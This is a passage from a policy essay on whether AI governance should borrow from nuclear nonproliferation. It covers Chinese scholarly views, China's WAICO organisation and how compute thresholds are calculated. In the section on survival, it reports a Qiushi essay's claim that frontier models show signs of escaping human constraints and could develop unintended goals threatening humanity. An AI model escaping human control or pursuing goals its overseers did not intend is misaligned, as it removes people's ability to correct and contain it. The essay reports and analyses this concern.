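The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap may be longer than any of these figures. The gap is also not clearly closing. By his measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Still, by all of these measures, models that are free to download can do within a year what only a few companies' models could do before.

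Followers can also manage with far less hardware. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148, compared with 147 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Kimi's training used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Grok's an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as much. Epoch rates the Grok figure as speculative, so the ratio could be far off. Even if it were only ten, a limit on chips would constrain the first developer to reach a given level much more than those who reach it six months later.

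But AI spreads partly because companies that train models on large clusters of chips choose to publish the weights, and the companies able to train near the frontier are few enough for governments to regulate. Much of the openness that Su and Jia treat as part of the nature of AI is the release policy of a few firms, many of them Chinese. Their contrast between concentrated and diffuse production holds for models already published, which nobody can recall, but mostly fails for training at the frontier.

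### Dangers that nobody can specify

Su and Jia say that nuclear regulators face "information asymmetry" (信息不对称), meaning that they know what the danger is but not how it is distributed. Inspection suits that problem, because an inspector who knows what a hidden enrichment plant looks like can search for one. With AI, Su and Jia see "common ignorance" (共同无知), in which no one, including the regulator, can foresee what the harm will be or where it will appear. The nuclear powers could compete and still work together against proliferation because they agreed on what had to be prevented, and Su and Jia see no such agreement on AI.

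This is too sweeping, as an article in the same issue of their journal helps to show. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), classifies AI risks by how easily people can identify them. Testing and audits can often catch faulty algorithms, data leaks and system failures. Slow social effects and interactions between AI systems are much harder to foresee. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, adds that a risk can become easier to identify as techniques improve and data accumulate. He expects even rivals who distrust each other to cooperate on containing a danger that is both grave and identifiable, and he cites Xi and President Biden's emphasis in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

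Cyberattack has become an identifiable risk of this kind. In July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3, British and American government testers gave the model hacking tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The content of that risk is known, but it remains hard to know who will use the model and against whom. This is close to what Su and Jia call information asymmetry. Common ignorance still fairly describes AI's long-run effects on societies, and failures that no tester has thought to look for.

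The contrast also oversimplifies the nuclear side. If Röhrlich is right that the founders of the nuclear order were as unsure of their technology as politicians now are of AI, then nuclear regulators learned what to look for as they went.

### One authority or many

Su and Jia argue that nuclear dangers called for a central authority, while AI governance has grown into a "regime complex" (机制复合体), a set of overlapping institutions with nobody in overall charge. The European Union, the United States, Britain and China have each built their own rules, using tools such as risk grading, audits and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. Su and Jia see little reason to expect these differences to fade.

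That accurately describes what governments have done so far, but it does not show that a central body would fail, just as the lack of a nuclear inspectorate in 1950 did not show that one could never work. Nuclear control was never under a single authority either. Besides the IAEA and the NPT, Klyman and Piliero mention an export-control regime for missiles and American nuclear-energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. This is the weakest of the three contrasts, because both fields have many institutions. The real difference is that the nuclear field also has an inspectorate with legal powers.

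### Why people keep making the comparison

Su and Jia, who consider the nuclear analogy poor, trace its popularity to two errors, one of which they call the disruptive-technology error (颠覆性技术误区). A disruptive technology is one that stands out from the others of its time. This is true of both nuclear weapons and AI, but being unusual is the main thing they share. A sound analogy, they argue, matches the underlying relations of cause and effect. The nuclear analogy leads people to treat AI as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy over open research, and to spend heavily on AI with money that might have gone to whatever technology comes next.

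They also think that the nuclear comparison did much to persuade people that AI is revolutionary. That may have been true in 2023, but the belief now has better support, which doesn't depend on the comparison. UK AISI found that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

The Cold War error (冷战误区) is to see relations between the United States and China as a repeat of those between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet and American blocs hardly traded with each other, and each largely gained what the other lost. Su and Jia describe today's world as multipolar, with the American and Chinese economies deeply entangled. They say Cold War thinking makes each side believe it must win and leaves out every other country and organisation.

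They are right about the two economies as a whole, but less so about AI. China's chip market is separating from America's, and Klyman and Piliero put the two countries' combined share of the world's AI computing power at more than two-thirds. The nuclear precedent also includes cooperation between rivals. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share AI safety technology similarly.

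Su and Jia then distinguish two ways of using a historical analogy. Some people sincerely believe that the past case resembles the present one and base their policy on it, while others already have a policy and pick the history that supports it. Su and Jia find both uses in discussions of AI. They attribute much of the sincere use to habit, since many scholars of AI and security spent years on nuclear questions. They name Horowitz as one of these scholars, though he rejected the comparison. As an example of strategic use, they say American hawks promote the Cold War parallel to rally support at home for a hard line on China.

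The distinction is useful because evidence can change the mind of someone who sincerely believes the analogy but has little effect on someone who uses it strategically. It also applies to critics of the analogy, though Su and Jia do not apply it to them. American officials have used the language of AI proliferation to justify restrictions on Chinese companies, so a Chinese author has a national interest in discrediting it, whether or not that interest played any part here. Neither side's motives determine whether the comparison is sound.

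### What the critics would put in its place

Su and Jia's recommendations are mostly about how people think and talk about AI. They believe societies must learn to live with uncertainty, so they want scholars to return to the technology itself and help make the subject less frightening. They want experts to explain the risks to the public with less alarming comparisons. They suggest the internet and biotechnology to illustrate AI's decentralised character, electricity and the steam engine to illustrate its breadth, and food safety as a model of regulation. They also want experts to separate short-term from long-term risks, so that talk of superintelligence does not distract from present problems. They advise policymakers to make decisions openly, avoid policies driven by fear, and include companies and other interested groups in the negotiations. Su and Jia hope dialogue will gradually turn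 the various national practices into a global mechanism.

Su and Jia do not say what that mechanism would do, and they propose no treaty, inspections or rule for a developer about to publish a dangerous model. Horowitz and Kahn are more concrete and would build on existing bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Klyman and Piliero would restrain conduct where possession cannot be controlled. They suggest that states could give notice of AI accidents or of the start of a large training run, much as the Incidents at Sea Agreement required Washington and Moscow to warn each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres. The duty would fall on whoever was running the computing cluster, with no list of countries allowed to have one, but other governments would still need a way to detect unannounced runs.

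## The view that AI governance should borrow from nonproliferation

Liao Fan (2026) proposes borrowing from nuclear nonproliferation in *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理* ("Advancing Global AI Governance Together"), a September 2026 article for the state-run Guangming Daily. He also condemns AI monopolies and the "small yard, high fence" restrictions that certain unnamed countries use to shut others out of chips and large models. He writes that terrorist groups and international crime gangs can get capable AI from open models or from commercial APIs, through which companies sell access to their models, and use it for deepfakes, cyberattacks and making dangerous materials.

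According to ChinaTechNews, Liao wants countries to explore mechanisms inspired by nuclear nonproliferation for monitoring AI misuse and sharing information about it. This proposal is far milder than the site's headline about treating AI like nukes, because such mechanisms would not license developers, cap computing power or forbid any country to build a model. Liao also asks regulators not to define national security so broadly that it restricts other countries' legitimate right to develop. He worries about developing countries mainly because many cannot detect misuse, which makes it easier for misuse to happen there, and shared information would help them.

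Kyle Chan, an American contributor to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, suggests that Washington and Beijing share what misusers attempted, with examples of their prompts, patterns in their behaviour and the likely culprits. This could work for commercial APIs, which Liao names as a source of danger, because the company running the model can see what its customers ask for. It would do much less about open models, which Liao also names, because nobody can watch their users.

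### What the Tsinghua authors would borrow

Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), explains in the most detail what AI governance could take from the nuclear system. He discusses the NPT without criticising its two classes of state. In his Brookings essay, he credits the nuclear system with keeping the bomb from non-state actors, mainly terrorists and criminals. Governments strictly controlled the materials. Export controls and conventions made each state answerable for the laboratories, companies and people on its territory, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

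Zheng thinks that controlling materials would not work for AI because the technology is cheap, commercial and already widespread. He would still make each state responsible for preventing misuse at home, and he wants China and the United States to agree on red lines that other countries could later adopt through the UN. AI nonproliferation, he writes, should "avoid comprehensive technology denial regimes". Zheng keeps the aim of the nuclear model but changes its tools, while Su and Jia, who start from much the same differences between AI and nuclear technology, reject the model.

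His essay also appears in a Chinese collection that CISS published in March 2026, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security"). The collection followed talks in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. The six contributors agree that the danger is real but disagree considerably about how much to control.

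Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at CISS, proposes the broadest controls. He wants to put powerful models and key equipment under multilateral export controls and require cloud companies to vet customers who train large models on rented chips. He also wants governments to hold developers responsible for their open models after release. Sun concedes that current export controls mostly serve to win a technological competition, but he thinks they have also made it somewhat harder for unidentified users to get strong models. His example is the American rules of January 2025, which Su and Jia liken to Cold War controls. Those rules sorted countries into tiers and put China in the lowest, which makes them an awkward precedent for a policy aimed at terrorists.

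Sun's evidence of terrorist use is mostly about propaganda. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the group's claim of responsibility. Sun calls terrorists' use of language models so far scattered and experimental. This evidence is a good reason to watch the problem closely but a weak one for export controls, which would have to be justified by what terrorists might do with better models.

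Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, thinks the debate over open and closed models is too simple. She would base release decisions on specific abilities. General reasoning and programming help could be open, but a model with a proven ability to assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with advanced deception, would get only a restricted release. Developers would test models with outside experts before release and widen access in stages. She cites a December 2025 RAND study in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Two of the three were closed, which supports her view that keeping the weights private is not enough.

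Xiao's distinction between programming and dangerous skills was already hard to maintain a month later. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, which *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li Yan, 2026) describes as outstanding at programming and able to find and exploit software flaws by itself. A model that writes excellent code may also be good at breaking into other people's software, and anyone applying a rule that sorts models by ability would have to decide which of these skills determines the model's category.

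Lu Chuanying, who led the 2023 Shanghai paper on international AI rules and now teaches at Tongji University, looks outside the nuclear field. In the Tsinghua collection, he proposes a binding convention based on lessons from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The convention would set minimum standards for safety reviews of open models and for algorithmic transparency, with regular assessments and money to help countries comply. Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol had two classes of member, but it gave developing countries later deadlines and a fund to pay for the change. Lu does not give this as his reason for choosing it, but it is a good one, because it shows that a treaty can treat countries differently without giving the strongest the best terms.

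Li Qiang, of the China University of Political Science and Law, focuses on domestic measures. China has no single AI act and relies on laws about cybersecurity, data, personal information and biosecurity, along with narrower rules on generative AI. He also cites industry commitments, under which 18 companies disclosed their safety measures in July 2025, and recommends limiting the deployment of high-risk models.

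Qi Haotian is the most wary of restriction. He wants stronger institutions and technical safeguards "rather than imposing broad limitations on capability diffusion", as the Brookings version puts it. He warns that rules built around containment could raise barriers for late-developing countries, and he sees a better example in public health, where laboratories and governments share early warnings. Sun's export controls would probably satisfy him only if they were very narrow.

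### Why it matters who the controls are aimed at

A rule that keeps a dangerous capability from terrorists does not lower any country's rank, just as governments do not lose status by forbidding their citizens to own nuclear weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states equally to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Article II of the NPT, by contrast, denies nuclear weapons to governments themselves, but only to those of non-nuclear-weapon states.

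Liao can attack technology monopolies and borrow from nonproliferation without contradicting himself, because he objects to some states holding others back but wants to monitor non-state actors. Focusing on non-state actors also makes it easier for rivals to cooperate. Zheng argues that neither China nor the United States would have to limit its own AI development, and Xiao thinks that cooperating against misuse could help build trust between countries that have little of it.

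The Chinese and English versions of Zheng's essay differ, however, on what to restrict. The Chinese text aims to restrict the most dangerous and uncontrollable ways of using AI, while the Brookings version aims to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous "capabilities and enabling inputs". A ban on certain uses would still let anyone own the technology, whereas a limit on inputs requires someone to decide who may buy them. The difference may be an editor's work, and Zheng does not say which inputs he means. If they include chips, his proposal is closer to a denial regime than his warning against one suggests.

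Military AI is a harder case because the worry there is mainly about states. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A New Stage in US-China AI Competition under Trump 2.0"), Lu and Cai (2025) list preventing the spread of intelligent weapons among the areas where China and the United States have considerable room to cooperate. They describe an "imitative" spread (模仿型扩散), in which other governments see the two countries building military AI and hurry to build their own. They name Israel, South Korea and Russia among those already testing such weapons.

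Lu and Cai want Beijing and Washington to agree on red lines for autonomous weapons, deepfakes and AI-assisted attacks, to make their methods of testing models compatible, and to set up a crisis hotline like those of the Cold War. These measures would restrain the two leading powers themselves. An agreement that let them keep their own systems while stopping others from following would come very close to repeating the NPT, but Lu and Cai do not propose one. Their proposals owe more to arms control between Washington and Moscow than to nonproliferation, and Chinese scholars had discussed that precedent for some time. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("AI's International Security Challenges and Their Governance"), reviewed ideas for military AI that included treaties, non-binding codes of conduct and agreements among great powers, and expected none to prevail soon.

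Lu and Cai therefore name nonproliferation as a goal but propose no rule for achieving it. They do not say what a country without intelligent weapons would have to give up or what it would get in return, and whether the treaty comparison holds would depend on those answers.

### How controls on criminals also bind states

The two targets are hard to separate in practice. A developer that withholds a model's weights to keep them from criminals also keeps them from a health ministry in a poor country. Similarly, a chip supplier worried about resale to a criminal group will want to know the final user, and will be most reluctant to sell where the authorities cannot check who that is. These are often the countries with the least computing power.

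Lu acknowledges part of this danger. He writes that malicious groups can settle in developing countries where governance is weak, and that governments and companies may come to fear that capacity building will help such groups. This caution about terrorists would widen the gap between countries even if no one wanted a monopoly.

Separating states from non-state actors was easier with nuclear weapons because private buyers had no legitimate use for them. Most legitimate users of AI are companies, universities and individuals. Li defines non-state actors broadly enough to include companies, academic institutions and campaigning organisations as well as terrorists. He does not propose denying AI to all of them, but his definition covers DeepSeek and any start-up through which a latecomer might enter the field. In the Brookings essays, Qi says that the worlds of states and non-state actors "are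 not insulated from one another", because models, data and skilled people move between them.

The Chinese word 扩散 (*kuosan*) complicates the comparison because it means both the proliferation of weapons and the ordinary diffusion of a technology. A Chinese author who wants to prevent *kuosan* may be thinking of terrorists, but Su and Jia also use the word for the process that, in their view, gives AI most of its value.

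The proposals vary greatly in how far they would reach beyond criminals. The last column below is inferred from how the measures would work, because the proposals do not state it explicitly.

| Measure | Proposed by | Intended target | Who else it would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of misuse | Liao | Terrorists and criminals | Hardly anyone |
| Red lines for the most dangerous uses | Zheng | Misuse by non-state actors | Every state that adopts them, on the same terms |
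| Minimum safety reviews of open models | Lu | Unsafe releases | Users everywhere, if a review delays or blocks a model |
| Release in stages, according to ability | Xiao | Models with dangerous skills | Governments and companies without early access |
| Background checks on cloud customers | Sun | Anonymous users of rented chips | Latecomers with no data centres of their own |
| Export controls on strong models and key equipment | Sun | Terrorists and unidentified buyers | Countries outside the group of suppliers |

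These measures can be judged by whether a government that had broken no rule could still be refused. Liao's information sharing could not lead to such a refusal, and Zheng's red lines, in their Chinese form, would rule out only uses that were forbidden to everyone. Sun's export controls could lead to one, depending on who ran them and how they treated countries with weak enforcement. Sun recognizes this problem and asks rule-makers to take account of the Global South's views and not simply label its countries unsafe. His advice is sensible, but it does not give a refused buyer any right to appeal.

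### The Chinese replies on open models

Open-weight models pose the biggest problem for the view that AI governance should borrow from nonproliferation, because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) cites Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 as evidence that China has become one of the world's leading AI powers. A limit on publishing such models would therefore restrict a leading power's companies as well as the latecomers who use their models.

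Open release is also part of China's answer to American restrictions. Lu and Cai point out that a company can distribute open-source code without shipping hardware, which lets it get around embargoes on chips and model weights. They expect China to build a global AI ecosystem based on open models. Zhang and Chen describe China's approach to capacity building as combining open source with local deployment, in which a country runs the model on its own territory. Beijing would find it difficult to offer this to the Global South while supporting strict limits on publication.

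Xiao replies that governments can restrict dangerous abilities without restricting openness itself. A developer could delay releasing the weights of a worrying model until safety research caught up, and publish other models as usual. Xiao also sees a risk of new monopolies if only a few technology giants hold the strongest models, and Li Yan thinks this concentration of power may intensify geopolitical competition. Closing models for safety could therefore create the division that the comparison with the treaty is meant to warn against.

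Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, wants countries to recognise one another's AI safety tests. In *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* ("Building Institutions for Global AI Governance"), Xue (2026) proposes that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, work on this and on capacity building with open models. With mutual recognition, a country that started late in AI would not have to depend on one foreign government's judgment of a model's safety. Xue leaves the most sensitive questions to talks between great powers and small groups of countries, and does not say who would stop the release of a model that failed its safety tests.

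*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, describes AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in several cities and criminals using open-source tools to mass-produce false content. It also criticizes geopolitical rivalry for holding up cooperation on open-source sharing. Both concerns are reasonable, but the essay does not say which should take priority when the same model is useful to a poor country and to a criminal gang.

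In the British and American test of Kimi K3 before its release, the model's hacking skills were well behind the frontier, so no one had to choose between safety and openness. It is still unclear whether a Chinese company would hold back a model that proved more dangerous, or whether Beijing would want it to.

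## China's official alternative: a UN-centred institution and a right to develop AI

Beijing has backed the idea of an international AI institution since October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, three months after Guterres put his own proposal to the Security Council. The Initiative is a short statement of principles that supports talks at the UN on creating an institution to govern AI. It also states that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back.

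An agency with real powers could meet these conditions if its limits applied equally to every country. The Initiative favours testing AI systems and grading them by risk, which such an agency might do. The Initiative does not mention the NPT, but an equal right to develop AI is incompatible with an NPT-style division of countries into two classes, in which a few may build the most powerful systems and the rest may not.

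Chinese officials have since said much more about the right to develop AI than about the institution's powers. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity building without a vote and with American support. The resolution is non-binding and covers only non-military systems. China also produced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, which the magazine India's World describes as a way to equip developing countries with infrastructure and technical expertise.

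The Chinese government's *Plan of Action on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists sovereignty and development ahead of safety and control among its principles. The order may mean little, but the plan's first action calls on governments, companies, researchers and citizens to build digital infrastructure faster and explore frontier technology together. Safety measures, including risk testing and sharing information about threats, come later. By contrast, proposals modelled on nuclear control usually start with what to restrict.

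Premier Li Qiang (not the legal scholar of the same name) proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference where the government released the plan. More than 1,500 people from 73 countries and regions attended, according to an account published by Fudan University. A year later, on 17 July 2026, Xi told the next conference that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) takes its title from this image. Xi also warned of a "new historical injustice" and made four points, about open innovation, risk, exchange between civilisations and better global governance, of which only the second was mainly about danger.

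Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South. In 2023, Beijing had wanted the UN to discuss a body that would govern AI, but the body it launched has "cooperation" in its name and is legally separate from the UN.

### What WAICO can do

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister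 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun.

Most of these countries have signed the agreement but not yet approved it domestically. China's legislature was the first to do so, in a Standing Committee decision of 6 November (2026), and the Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the state news site Vesti (2026). Guo, quoted by the business news site Yicai (2026), still spoke of preparing the organisation and making it operational. WAICO therefore has a founding agreement and a host city, but almost no record to judge.

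WAICO's members are formally equal. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies. Each member has one vote in the Council, which looks for consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority, writes Anna Sytnik, a member of the BRICS–Russia expert council, in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) ("The Intellectual Majority"), a column about the agreement's text for the newspaper Kommersant. If all 38 signatories join and vote, a decision without consensus needs 26 votes, so 13 members can block it.

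China can do neither alone. By contrast, any of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT can block an amendment to the treaty, and the IAEA's statute reserves seats on its Board of Governors for the members most advanced in atomic technology. WAICO has no reported equivalent of either privilege.

Xinhua set out WAICO's planned work three days after the signing, in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) ("WAICO to Focus on Three Areas of Work"). WAICO will first build capacity through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. It will then match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage members to build open-source software together. It will also support the UN's role and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that UN members adopted in 2024. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*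 (2026), published by RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds two tasks to this list, harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems work together.

It is unclear who will pay for this. Xinhua's list of what the agreement covers includes aims, functions, structure, voting and membership, but not funding. The most definite promise at the launch came from Xi, who offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is seven or eight places a year for each of the 130 or so developing countries. It would help a small ministry train its staff, but would not supply the chips and data centres that most of these countries lack.

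### The IAEA's first job without its second

The official accounts do not describe WAICO as having the power to inspect data centres, license developers or set compute thresholds. Xinhua's report says that joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on members' AI development or affect their cooperation with outsiders, which comes close to ruling out such powers. The word "unnecessary" still allows for some constraints, and the work on technical standards could also lead to them. Members could, for example, agree on a common test for dangerous models and each write it into their own law, but WAICO would have no evident means of checking whether they had done so.

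WAICO has a version of the IAEA's promotion role but not its verification role. Sytnik reports that the agreement limits WAICO's activities to civilian uses, but this limit works quite differently from the IAEA's concern with peaceful purposes. IAEA inspectors visit civilian plants to check whether material is being diverted to a weapons programme. WAICO will have nothing to do with military AI, so it does not need to determine where civilian work ends.

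Its members also get something like the NPT's promise of peaceful use without accepting the duties that non-nuclear states took on in exchange. Because the organisation restricts no country, it avoids the unequal restrictions that prompted the comparison with the treaty. It also lacks most of what Altman and Guterres wanted from an IAEA for AI.

The IAEA's history gives some encouragement that WAICO could take on the second job later, since the IAEA gained its wide inspection duties only with the NPT. However, the IAEA's founding statute already provided for safeguards on projects that the agency assisted, so the treaty had an inspectorate to build on. WAICO would apparently need new powers as well as new staff. Its members, who joined on the assurance that membership would not restrict them, would also have to want these changes.

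### A warning about survival, and where it leads

Alarm about AI has spread beyond Chinese specialists. The November 2026 Qiushi essay, published under the byline Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. The essay calls for flexible rules, respect for sovereignty and joint work on the weather, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has a similar fear, proposes caps on training and the tracking of chips.

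Qing Yuan argues for flexibility on the grounds that AI is unlike anything that already exists. In Qing Yuan's view, AI improves itself quickly and unpredictably, so governments have no mature experience of governance to copy. Each sovereign state should therefore be free to choose rules that suit its conditions, and nobody should push "a single regulatory template" on the others. Taken literally, this rules out copying the NPT or the IAEA. The essay names neither, so it rejects the nuclear model only by implication, whereas Su and Jia reject it explicitly.

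Qing Yuan also criticises certain unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and for bypassing the UN to form club-like groups that promote one set of values and ignore what the Global South wants. The essay blames this behaviour for the loss of trust between great powers, which it says has stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessments. It supports this criticism with statistics on who holds the world's AI resources.

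Since rival blocs will not agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. Successful projects would build trust for harder negotiations. This is a common diplomatic method and a sensible one between governments that suspect each other. But two governments could run a flood-warning system together for a decade without learning anything about each other's most powerful models, which are the ones that might escape control.

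The method is also slow. Qing Yuan complains that negotiating a single technical standard can take years, and that rules tend to catch up with a danger only after it has spread. The essay also reports that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. If so, leaving them until after the easy subjects is very risky. The essay proposes faster research on tools for tracing software flaws and detecting deepfakes, and says that AI should help to monitor AI, but these measures would help more against deepfakes and cyberattacks than against an intelligence explosion.

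The essay's remedy for weak enforcement similarly falls short of its complaint. Qing Yuan writes that countries endorse the same principles but do not recognise one another's audits or ways of grading risk, so they discuss rules at length without deciding anything. The essay then calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross and for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not say where those lines lie or who would detect violations. It proposes more dialogue and more compatible national rules, which would make audits easier to compare but would not oblige anyone to submit to one.

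A country can oppose a single template and still accept some common rules. Resolution 1540 binds every state equally, and each carries it out through its own laws. AI red lines could work the same way, and one of Qing Yuan's own examples shows why they might need to. The essay says that in 2026 a flaw in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that governments' incompatible rules for reporting and disclosing such flaws prolonged the damage. A common reporting rule would have helped without lowering any country's standing. Qing Yuan recommends more compatible rules in general but does not propose a common reporting rule.

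### Whether the programme mainly serves China

Critics can point first to WAICO's membership. India's World notes that the founders include no Western or strongly Western-aligned country and that none is likely to join. A commentary from the Hungarian university Ludovika says the European Union is absent partly because its binding AI law is probably incompatible with WAICO. China is by far the strongest AI power among the signatories, so a service that matches countries needing AI with countries supplying it will probably find many customers for Chinese companies. Common technical standards could make those customers reluctant to switch suppliers.

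Sytnik, writing in a WAICO member country, asks whether the organisation will turn the Global South's numerical majority into technological strength or mainly widen China's influence. She notes that most states take part in discussing AI rules, while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. Giving each member one vote in the Council does not change who controls these resources. A Secretariat in Shanghai may also have more influence than would be expected from the Council's voting rules, because officials who draft programmes and choose partners shape much of what members later vote on.

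The absence of binding limits also suits China. A WAICO limit on the largest training runs would mainly restrict Chinese companies, since few other members have developers near the frontier. Founding an organisation devoted to capacity building lets Beijing lead an international AI body without exposing its own laboratories to inspection. This is an inference from what WAICO does, and no Chinese official gives it as a motive.

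China also faces a charge of inconsistency over the UN. It objects to clubs that bypass the UN, yet China Economic Review, relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system. According to Beijing Review's *Charting global governance for Ai* (2026), the UN had already held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, ten days before the Shanghai conference, and a 40-member scientific panel presented its first assessment at the Geneva meeting.

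China has a fairly good reply to the charge that WAICO bypasses the UN. Guterres attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Xinhua says that WAICO will discuss cooperation with the UN, though this describes a future connection rather than an existing one. The IAEA is also a separate organisation with its own statute and members, and it is not usually accused of bypassing the UN.

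Chinese authors answer the charge that WAICO gives China influence by comparing the organisation with American policy. According to a summary in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute contrasts an inclusive, open-source approach led by China with an American one built on export controls and exclusive groups. Xu (2025), a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, had already answered American talk of "techno-authoritarian" ambitions by presenting the planned organisation as a response to a divided technological world. Neither argument disproves that China gains influence. Generosity with training and open models can itself bring a country a great deal of influence, as Atoms for Peace did for the United States.

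Open membership is a better answer, because WAICO, unlike the NPT, gives every country that joins the same status. Its signatories also include countries that are not close friends of Beijing, such as Vietnam and Brunei, whose maritime claims in the South China Sea overlap with China's. But WAICO requires so little of its members that a signature shows only that a government expects some benefit and sees little risk.

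Beijing's answer on binding limits is the weakest. Countries such as Tanzania and Laos have no frontier laboratories to inspect and much to gain from training and usable models, so an organisation of such countries can reasonably help its members before it polices them. That does not excuse China, which has frontier laboratories and whose own Party journal now describes the danger to human survival as real. China could invite inspection of its largest training runs without restricting any other member, but neither the WAICO programme nor the Qiushi essay proposes this.

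## Whether compute thresholds and licences would create permanent classes of state

The World AI Cooperation Organization has no evident power to limit anyone's AI. Proposals that would impose limits often express them as an amount of training compute, which is the same for every country. The NPT, by contrast, used a fixed date, 1 January 1967, to settle each country's class permanently. A compute threshold can also divide countries, depending on what happens to developers who reach it and who has the power to change it.

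### What a threshold counts

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Roughly two of these go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to correct it. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only that part.)

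A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and it gives the model's developer extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The example model is above the European threshold and below the former American one.

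ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly gave the American threshold in operations per second. The order counted total operations over the whole training run, so the speed of the computing cluster made no difference. The Chinese technology site Laoyaoba published a translation of the story, including the complaint that such numbers are arbitrary. The investor Ben Horowitz had asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size.

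Thresholds also become outdated quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model after one year with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under both thresholds, and after three years with about 7 × 10²³. A single invention can have a similar effect. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

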